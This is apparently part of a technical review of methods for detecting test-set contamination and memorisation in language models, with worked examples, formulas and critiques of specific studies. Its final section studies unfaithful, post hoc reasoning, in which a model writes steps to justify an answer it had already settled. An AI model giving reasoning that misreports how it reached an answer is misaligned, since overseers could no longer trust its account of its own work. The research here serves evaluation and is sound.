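Reddy and Karmakar flagged a question as contaminated if a model either partly matched the hidden option or restored the missing word. This rule flagged 72.5% of questions on average, and they conclude that the models have memorised most of the sample. The evidence doesn't support so high a figure. They give the chance of restoring the word as about 0.002%, but that is the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, and a language model uses the context. Anyone can restore the missing word in "17 boxes of 24 ____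 and gives away 39 pencils" without having seen the question.

The baseline for partial matches, about 5%, has a similar problem, because Reddy and Karmakar did not measure it on questions that the models couldn't have seen. A separate web search found substantial overlap in wording together with the correct answer for only 13.8% of the same questions. The researchers attribute the gap to memorisation that a web search can't detect, but false alarms would produce the same gap.

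The results for DeepSeek-R1 are especially odd. They seem more likely to come from an error in how the researchers' program read R1's replies than from R1 storing the ideas in the questions without their wording, as Reddy and Karmakar suggest. Even a model that remembered none of the questions should restore some missing words from context, but R1 restored none in 513 attempts. In the same study, it also answered only 29.2% of a set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from random choice. If the program took in R1's written reasoning along with its answer, for example, the text would often overlap with the hidden option but never match it exactly.

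Newly written questions provide a better baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden options much less often on new questions about machine learning and finance than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. Only the success rate above this baseline is evidence of contamination, and only if the old and new questions are equally predictable.

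*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) points out that the method doesn't work on open-ended problems, such as those in GSM8K, because they have no answer options to hide.

### Comparing the original order with shuffled orders

A dataset usually appears online as a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than any other order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a statistical test.

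The tester joins all the questions into one long text $X$ and obtains the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. The tester then does the same for $m$ shuffled copies $X_{\pi_1}, \dots, X_{\pi_m}$, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\log p(X_{\pi_j}) > \log p(X)\right]}{m+1}.$$

For example, if none of 99 shuffled copies is more probable than the original, $\hat{p}$ is 1/100. A model that hadn't seen the file would produce such a result only once in 100 tests. The method's main strength is this guarantee about false alarms, which the other tests in this section lack.

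The simple version can never give a value below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. For block $S_i$, they calculate how much more probable the original order is than the average shuffled one:

$$s_i = \log p(S_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\,\log p(S_{i,\pi}).$$

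If the model has not seen the dataset, these differences should average zero. A standard t-test shows whether the observed average is too high to be due to chance.

To find out how many copies the test needs, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on mostly Wikipedia text. They added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each, repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test did not detect the three sets that appeared once (p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48), but the p-values for sets that appeared ten times or more were all below one in a billion. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

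Oren and colleagues then applied the test to four public models, LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers ran about 30 tests, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, and they warn that correcting for this puts the result right at the boundary of significance.

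The assumption about order can also fail, because a model may favour the published order of questions it has never seen if they are numbered, get harder as they go on, or have near-duplicates next to them. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. They also excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because the test flagged those files even for models that could not have seen them.

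The paper's test requires token probabilities, so it isn't black-box in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. The probabilities must be for text the tester supplies, so a chat service that gives them only for its own replies isn't enough. Where the test can be run, it gives evidence about a whole file but can't show which questions the model remembers, let alone which answers.

### Measuring how closely samples crowd around one wording

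Semantic entropy, described earlier, groups answers by meaning and ignores differences in wording, but those differences may help reveal memorisation. A model that solves the pencil problem afresh ten times will probably reach 369 in ten slightly different ways, while one that recites a stored solution may use nearly the same words each time. The semantic entropy of the final answers is 0 in both cases.

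*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measures this crowding with edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. If each word is a token, "369 pencils are left" and "369 pencils remain" have an edit distance of 2, because turning the first into the second means replacing "are" with "remain" and deleting "left".

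Their method is called CDD, for *contamination detection via output distribution*. The tester draws one answer $s_0$ at temperature zero and $n$ further samples $s_1, \dots, s_n$ at a higher temperature. The *peakedness* for question $x$ is the share of samples that are close to $s_0$:

$$\text{Peak}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha\, l\right].$$

Here ED is the edit distance, $l$ is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. A long sample therefore counts as close if it differs from $s_0$ by at most five tokens. CDD flags the question if the peakedness is above 0.01, so one close sample out of 50 is enough.

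The threshold can be so low because long texts rarely repeat by chance. Even if the model gives each token of a text an average probability of 0.95, it will reproduce 100 tokens exactly in only about 0.6% of samples. In experiments with four models that Dong and colleagues had deliberately trained on test questions, CDD had an AUROC of 0.76 for programming problems and 0.85 for school mathematics. The best of the other methods scored 0.57 and 0.70. CDD also worked when the models had trained on reworded copies of the questions.

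By the same reasoning, CDD will fail when the model replies with only "369", because samples will match whether it recalled the number or calculated it. Lan and colleagues object that programming problems favour the method, because code's strict syntax leaves fewer ways to write the same solution. Instruction tuning can also make a model's wording vary less, so CDD could flag questions the model has never seen.

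*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) examined the opposite error, where the model has trained on the questions and CDD misses it. Sela trained three small Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on 300 problems from GSM8K and another 100 that appeared once, five times or ten times, then tested whether CDD could distinguish those 100 from 100 new ones. Some models updated all their parameters, and others updated only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA that needs less computation. The table shows the accuracy of CDD on the largest model after three passes through the material, alongside that of a test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Guessing would score 0.50.

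| Parameters trained | CDD: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | Perplexity: 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 6% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CDD did no better than chance in most conditions, even though Sela chose the threshold that gave the best result each time. It worked only when the model had begun to repeat one text across samples. For example, one problem asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. When only 0.2% of the model's parameters were updated in training, it produced solutions in the style of GSM8K, but their content differed from sample to sample. When all its parameters were updated, the samples followed the same sequence almost word for word.

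These models are far smaller than those in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and larger models memorise more readily, so the failure rate may not carry over. With larger models too, it matters whether the aim is to check a benchmark score or a particular answer. CDD missed contamination that perplexity detected easily, so a negative result can be misleading about whether a score is trustworthy. The same result may be correct about whether a particular answer is memorised, because a model that writes a different solution each time isn't reciting one.

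### Damaging the input or adding context

Another approach is to disturb the conditions under which a model recalls a text. Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Interpolation?*, do this with a method called PEARL. They convert the input to binary, flip some of the bits and convert it back, which has much the same effect as random typing errors. They increase the damage in steps, from 0% to 5% of the tokens, and the model performs the same task ten times at each step. If $m_j$ is its average performance at step $j$, its sensitivity to the damage is the largest drop between one step and the next:

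$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1}).$$

PEARL classifies the text as memorised if the sensitivity exceeds a threshold. The researchers hypothesise that recall fails suddenly when the input no longer matches the training text, while an answer based on general patterns gets worse gradually. For example, GPT-4o's ability to continue a Shakespeare poem collapsed once damage to the input passed 2%, but its ability to continue a news article published after the model's release declined more steadily. The hypothesis applies to stored wording, not to stored facts, which are much less sensitive to how the tester words the question.

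To test PEARL, Djiré and colleagues trained a small Pythia model for up to ten further rounds on 1,000 texts from its original training data, to make it memorise them. With a threshold of 0.2, PEARL flagged just over 20% of these texts and about 2% of 1,000 texts the model had not trained on. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model has seen the text, but PEARL missed most of the texts the model had seen many times.

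The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 100 samples each from three sources. With the lowest of three thresholds, PEARL flagged 60 programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, 42 passages from the Bible and 5 from the *New York Times*. With the highest, it flagged 23, 2 and 0. Djiré and colleagues chose their thresholds using programming problems published after GPT-4o's release, and a threshold that suits code may not suit scripture or news. When GPT-4o summarised the texts instead of continuing them, PEARL flagged only six of those it had flagged before, probably because a few typing errors don't prevent a good summary.

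In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has memorised a document by adding context before it, without changing the document itself. At selected points, they have the model predict the next token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset added. The extracts often help the model predict the right token if the document is new to it, but tend to disrupt predictions that were already right if it has memorised the document.

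The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one patent text from a Pythia model's training data, 11 predictions got worse and 2 got better, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, 1 got worse and 10 got better, for a score of 0.09. Across 11 open base models, the method distinguished datasets the models had seen from newer ones with an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a test based on continuing the text word for word. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference between old and new datasets may come from changes in style or subject.

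### A seen question can still get a reasoned answer

A positive result doesn't show that the training text included the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes pages that contain both a test question and its answer from pages that contain only the question. In one example, a web page matched an MMLU question but included neither the options nor the correct answer. A model trained on that page could complete the question perfectly but would still have to find the answer some other way.

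Even if the answer was in the training text, the model may not have stored it. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy of a dataset in the training text barely affected a model's score on it. A model that has stored the answer may also be able to work it out. In the pencil problem, a strong model can multiply 17 by 24 and would get 369 right whether or not it had seen the problem before.

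Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions it has seen and 70 of 100 new ones of equal difficulty. Having seen the questions then seems to account for about ten of the 80 correct answers. The comparison doesn't show which ten, or that the model reasoned its way to the other 70, because it may have recalled some answers that it could have worked out. To find out whether a particular answer depends on memory, the tester has to change the problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

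### A negative result does not clear a model

Each of these tests can miss a question that the model has seen. The dataset-order test missed every set that appeared only once, CDD missed questions that the model had learned from without reciting, and rewording more than halved the success of the truncation test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, that training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning after it has seen the questions weakens the signals that contamination tests rely on.

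The strongest models are among the hardest to test. Lau and colleagues' method worked poorly on the five commercial or large open models they tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but their scores for texts they had probably seen were close to their scores for texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that such capable models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra context rarely changes their predictions. The method also requires the tester to write the opening of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

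How much a negative result should reassure a tester depends on how often the test misses. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that a model has or hasn't seen a question, and uses a test that detects 30% of seen questions and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. After a positive result, the probability that the model has seen the question rises from 50% to 86%. After a negative one, it falls only to

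$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%.$$

Oren and colleagues measured how many copies of a dataset must appear in the training data for their test to detect it. From their negative results, they could therefore conclude that the public models were unlikely to have seen most of the datasets more than two to ten times. This conclusion applies only to exact copies in the published order.

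## What happens when the problem is changed?

A model that completes the pencil problem word for word has probably seen it, but it may still have calculated the answer, 369. Changing the problem can help show whether the model calculated the answer or recalled it. With 18 boxes instead of 17, a model that calculates should answer 393, while one that relies on its memory of the original may still answer 369.

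Among the wrong answers to this variant, 369 is the strongest evidence of recall. Suppose a model that recalls the original gives 369 to the variant 90% of the time. Suppose also that a model that calculates is wrong 5% of the time, with its errors split evenly among 20 numbers, including 369. The calculating model then gives 369 only 0.25% of the time, so the recalling model is 360 times as likely to give that answer. Other wrong numbers suggest the model was calculating. For example, 403 is ten too high, which looks like a slip in the subtraction, and 432 means the model left the subtraction out.

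### What a tester can change

| Change | New version of the pencil problem | Correct answer | Answer that suggests memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Crayons instead of pencils | 369 | None, because the answer stays the same |
| Numbers | 18 boxes | 393 | 369 |
| A condition | 18 boxes, with 24 pencils in the first and one more in each box than in the one before | 546 | 369 or 393 |
| The rules | 18 boxes, in a shop where "gives away" means "receives" | 471 | 369 or 393 |

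Changing the names, like paraphrasing, tests whether the model depends on familiar wording. If it fails when the pencils become crayons, it probably relied on the original text. If it still answers 369, it may have recalled the number or calculated it.

Changing the numbers makes the stored answer wrong, but the same method still works. Changing a condition can make the method wrong too. If the first of the 18 boxes holds 24 pencils and each later box holds one more than the one before, the shop starts with 18 × 24 + (1 + 2 + … + 17) = 585 pencils and ends with 546. A model that answers 393 has applied the old method, and a model that answers 369 has repeated the old answer. With 17 boxes the tester couldn't tell these two errors apart, because the old method would also give 369. It is therefore best to choose numbers for which the correct answer, the old answer and the result of the old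 method all differ.

When a change to the rules conflicts with the usual meaning of "gives away", a wrong answer may come from a general habit of reading the phrase that way rather than from memory of this problem.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes generating variants automatically by exchanging the answer with one of the given numbers. In the new pencil problem, a shop would have an unknown number of boxes of 24 pencils, give away 39 and have 369 left, and the task would be to find the number of boxes. One language model writes the problem. Another checks that it has exactly one solution, that the text doesn't reveal the solution, and that the solution matches the hidden number. But a model that has memorised the original text could fill in the missing 17, so it is safer to change the numbers as well.

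Any edit can also accidentally make a problem unsolvable. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* checks for this by having a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer each original problem, a version with new numbers and a paraphrase. Its answers to the versions with new numbers typically matched its original answers less than 10% of the time, while its answers to the paraphrases often matched more than 95% of the time.

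### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

The best-known experiment with variants used school problems much like the one about pencils. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template set a range for each number and conditions such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants that need the same steps as the originals.

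Most of the 25 models the researchers tested did worse on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88.0% of the originals and 82.1% of the variants. Changing the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. The researchers also tried adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

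These models were from 2024 and most were small, and even for them the evidence was weaker than it looked. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, other researchers tested whether each model's two scores differed by more than chance would explain. They found no such difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. The main difficulty is that there are only 100 original questions, so a score of 88% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range includes the 82.1% that Phi-3.5-mini scored on the variants. But with so few originals, a test can easily miss a real drop. When the researchers compared seven models from different families as a group, they found weak evidence that the variants were harder (p = 0.047).

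The variants also contained larger numbers. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template drew totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-percentage-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate comes from a single template.

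Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the effect of larger numbers across the whole dataset. They retested 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model to each one's results:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2\gamma + u_t.$$

$V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ accounts for some templates being harder than others. $\gamma$ measures the size of the numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For the pencil problem, $\gamma$ is log 17 + log 24 + log 39, or about 4.2, and multiplying all three numbers by ten would raise it to 7.2. If $\beta_1$ is negative, the model does worse on variants even after allowing for the template and the size of the numbers.

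Without the term for the size of the numbers, eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants. With the term included, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. The difference for Phi-2, a small model, also disappeared when it wrote a short program for each problem instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

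The added clauses had a statistically significant effect on every model, but they may not have been irrelevant. Mentioning that five of the pencils are blue doesn't change how many are left, but if five are broken, a careful reader might leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant.

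With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. With only the 117 clauses that an AI judge accepted, it fell by at most two percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second AI judge accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop. The original result probably had more to do with ambiguous questions than with memory.

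### When the old method no longer works

Changing only the numbers in a problem can't reveal whether a model has memorised a method and applies it without checking that it fits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still solves the simple variant but fails on the hard one, and both variants have a different answer from the original. A second annotator checked every answer.

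The table shows the accuracy of five of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Accuracy changed little on the simple variants, but on the hard variants it was 12.9 percentage points lower than on the simple ones for Gemini and 16.5 points lower for o1-mini. The annotators deliberately wrote hard variants that need more advanced mathematics, so this drop alone doesn't show that the models were relying on memory. The wrong answers are better evidence of whether they were.

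In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle of the three therefore has to go second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in ten of 20 attempts, so it could solve the variant, but in about three of the ten errors it reduced the variant to the familiar original problem and answered 1/12.

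Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of those made by o1-mini and 25% of those made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 20 cases, the true figure for o1-mini could easily be between 22% and 61%. If the 40% estimate holds for all of o1-mini's errors, the model misapplied something it had memorised on about 9% of the hard variants. The judgement is also partly subjective, because a model that misreads a condition while reasoning from scratch may write the same solution as one that misapplies something memorised.

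Models seldom repeated the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, repeated answers made up less than 10% of the errors on hard variants. The researchers found only one case in which a model also reproduced its earlier text. The models mostly reused methods or overlooked the new conditions, so a tester who looks only for the old answer will miss most errors of this kind.

In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking for the variant. This helped nearly all the models on the simple variants. On the hard ones, the example fixed 24 to 40 errors but caused 18 to 40 new ones for every 100 that a large commercial model had made without it.

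Later work suggests that models also adapt their methods. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compares the problem-solving strategies in models' written solutions to 115 of the problems and their variants. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple variants and 84% of the hard ones, but its mix of strategies changed more from the original problems to the hard variants than to the simple ones. A lower score on hard variants therefore does not prove that a model has kept its old approach.

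The failure persists, however. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that all eleven leading models it covers sometimes reused remembered solutions when given altered logic puzzles. Some of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded in 2026, described earlier, look similar.

### Knights and knaves

Researchers who test public models usually have to guess what was in the training data. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training models on their own puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

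Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were lying, Ben would be a knight, so his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight, which is a contradiction. Ann is therefore a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben says "At least one of us is a knave" instead, Ann can't be a knight, because Ben would then be a knave telling the truth. So Ann is now the knave and Ben is the knight. This small change reverses the answer, so a model that repeats a memorised solution gets both people wrong.

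The researchers' program generated puzzles with two to eight people, replaced a statement or part of one, and computed the new solution. It also changed the wording by using unusual names or reordering the statements. In one version it changed the rules, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth.

To measure memorisation, they combined two quantities. Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. The score, called LiMem, is

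$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{consistently correct}}{\text{total}}.$$

For example, if a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30.

A low score can mean that the model reasons or that it solves hardly anything, so Xie and colleagues also check its accuracy. A model can also get a moderately high score without having memorised anything. For example, a model that solves each puzzle with probability 0.7, whether or not it has seen it, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 just because its errors fall at random. The score therefore needs a baseline from puzzles the model hasn't seen, which the researchers provide by scoring the models on both training puzzles and new ones.

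The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size, except two-person puzzles, for which they used 200. They trained some versions on the answers alone and others on worked solutions as well. GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles with three or five people. Memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. When the rules were changed to make knights liars, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models associated knights with honesty and did not apply the new rule, so the 0.8 may partly reflect a memorised convention.

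The same training also taught the models to solve new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would succeed only once in 256 tries, and memorised answers can't explain the result because there are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too.

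Llama's memorisation and reasoning grew together during training. Its memorisation score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed once they were changed fell. This is possible because the score multiplies that share by accuracy, which rose faster than the share fell. A model that has memorised a puzzle may therefore also be able to solve it, so failure on a variant is better treated as evidence of where the original answer came from than as proof that the puzzle was in the training data.

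Xie and colleagues then labelled individual puzzles. They counted a model's correct answer to a training puzzle as reasoned if the model also solved a variant of the puzzle, and as memorised if it didn't. A simple classifier that used features of the text predicted these labels with an AUROC of about 0.63 for models trained on answers alone and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini trained on worked solutions. Errors in the labels may have made them harder to predict, because a single slip on the variant would get a reasoned answer labelled as memorised.

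### Harder variants, slips and memorised methods

If a variant is harder than the original, accuracy will fall even if the model has memorised nothing. Keeping numbers the same size helps, but a tester can also measure the difference in difficulty by making the same kind of change to problems that the model hasn't seen. The extra loss on seen problems is

$$D = (\text{seen original} - \text{seen variant}) - (\text{unseen original} - \text{unseen variant}),$$

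where each term is an accuracy.

*MATH-Perturb* allows a rough version of this comparison. MATH has a training part, which developers may train models on, and a test part, which they are supposed to leave out. Huang and colleagues observed that the small drops on simple variants came mainly from the training part. The table shows the formula applied to their figures.

| Model | Training part: original → simple | Test part: original → simple | Extra loss, in points |
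|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% → 61.0% | 64.3% → 63.5% | 7.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% | −1.5 |

MetaMath shows the clearest sign of memorisation. It solved about a third of the training problems, but after a simple change to the problems, it did no better on the training ones than on the test ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell slightly less on the training problems than on the test problems, so its drop doesn't suggest that it had memorised the training problems. The two groups contain only 164 and 115 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The test problems are also public, so some models may have trained on them.

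A slip in arithmetic can look like recall when the new answer is close to the old one. If the shop still has 17 boxes but gives away 49 pencils, the correct answer is 359, and a model that makes a mistake in the tens column may well give the old answer, 369. The tester should use several variants, with numbers that make such a coincidence unlikely. If a calculating model gives the old answer by accident on one variant in 100, the chance of it doing so on all of three independent variants is one in a million.

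Letting a model run code reduces arithmetic slips but can introduce other mistakes. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) describes a problem that models solved almost perfectly in its original form. On the modified version, two methods in which the model writes code failed in 9 of 11 cases, while ordinary written reasoning failed in only 2. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the answer is still wrong if the model has set up the wrong calculation.

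*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always gets right and tests the model on seven kinds of rewrite of each one, including new names, distracting details and typing errors. One kind adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the model should reply that there is no solution. The model counts as robust on a problem if no kind of rewrite lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. If at least one kind lowers it by 25 points or more, the result counts as spurious. Cases in between get no label.

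Leaving out the unclear cases is sensible, but taking the largest of seven drops makes false alarms more likely. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on every kind of rewrite, tested ten times on each, would show at least one drop of 25 points or more on about 8% of problems. The label "spurious" also covers more than memorisation, since a model may fail because the typing errors made the question hard to read.

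A model that succeeds on variants may still be following a memorised routine. Its answers count as reasoned, as explained earlier, but the routine may work only for some problems. *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, a summary of the knights-and-knaves study, leaves open whether the trained models had learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles. A tester can look for such shortcuts by changing a condition or a rule so that the routine gives a wrong answer. Success on the new version makes a narrow shortcut less likely, but the model may have memorised a routine for that version too.

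The variants can also end up in training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the 5,000 variants made from them, so later models may have trained on them. Drawing new numbers for each test is safer. Testers can also give a model the same variants without letting it write out its reasoning, a method the next section discusses.

### Problems with no published answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature, so a model can't have memorised them from a published source. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

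Many of these problems are variants of published ones. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it so that the published answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had studied a similar problem in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

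GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run its own programs, and 46 without web search. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas on the four-dimensional problem. This is like answering 393 when the boxes no longer hold equal numbers of pencils. But both models had web access, so they may have copied the formulas from the paper instead of recalling them.

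Memory still contributed to the correct answers. Many of the problems require formulas that weren't in the prompt, but most models did almost as well without web search as with it. The researchers conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A correct answer to one of these problems may therefore combine recalled formulas with a new calculation.

The researchers can't rule out that some answers had leaked, because some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. However, the errors in the answer key are evidence against simple recall. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, as saying that Astra first scored in the late eighties. When the experts checked the disputed answers, they found several subtle mistakes in their own work, and the corrections raised the score to 98%. If Astra had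 been repeating leaked answers, it should have repeated those mistakes. The checking began with answers on which the models and the experts disagreed, so errors they shared may remain.

An open problem has no expert's answer that could leak. Chandra and colleagues point to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a solution can break down in finite time, along with a formal version that a computer can check.

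Because the proof is new, the model can't have recalled the whole argument, but it may have recalled many of the steps, and the finished proof doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed, or where the model's answers to familiar questions come from, so a model that can prove a new theorem may still answer 369 from memory.

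## What does the model's written reasoning show?

Before answering the pencil problem, a model may write "17 × 24 = 408 and 408 − 39 = 369". It may have used those steps to reach the answer, or it may have memorised 369 and written steps to fit it. The text would look the same either way. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and *post hoc* if the model wrote it when the answer was already settled.

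Reading the steps isn't enough to tell how the model reached its answer, so testers change the steps or the question. They cut the reasoning short, insert an error into it, add a hint to the question, or ask a comparison question both ways round. They can also make the model answer without any written reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The basic test, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all of them, the later sentences probably didn't affect it. In models of that time, the answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

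Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did the same with newer models from the Qwen3 family. If $A_i$ is the answer after $i$ sentences, and $A_0$ is the answer before any, the last change comes at

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}.$$

For example, a model might answer 360 before writing anything, and 369 after its first sentence, "17 × 24 = 408", and after every later sentence. Then $t^*$ is 0, and no sentence after the first changed the answer.

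Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% figure includes a task of choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, the answer changed at least once about half the time. When made to answer partway through their reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models switched to another answer and back within a few sentences about three times per response. A tester should therefore cut the reasoning at many points and count only changes that last.

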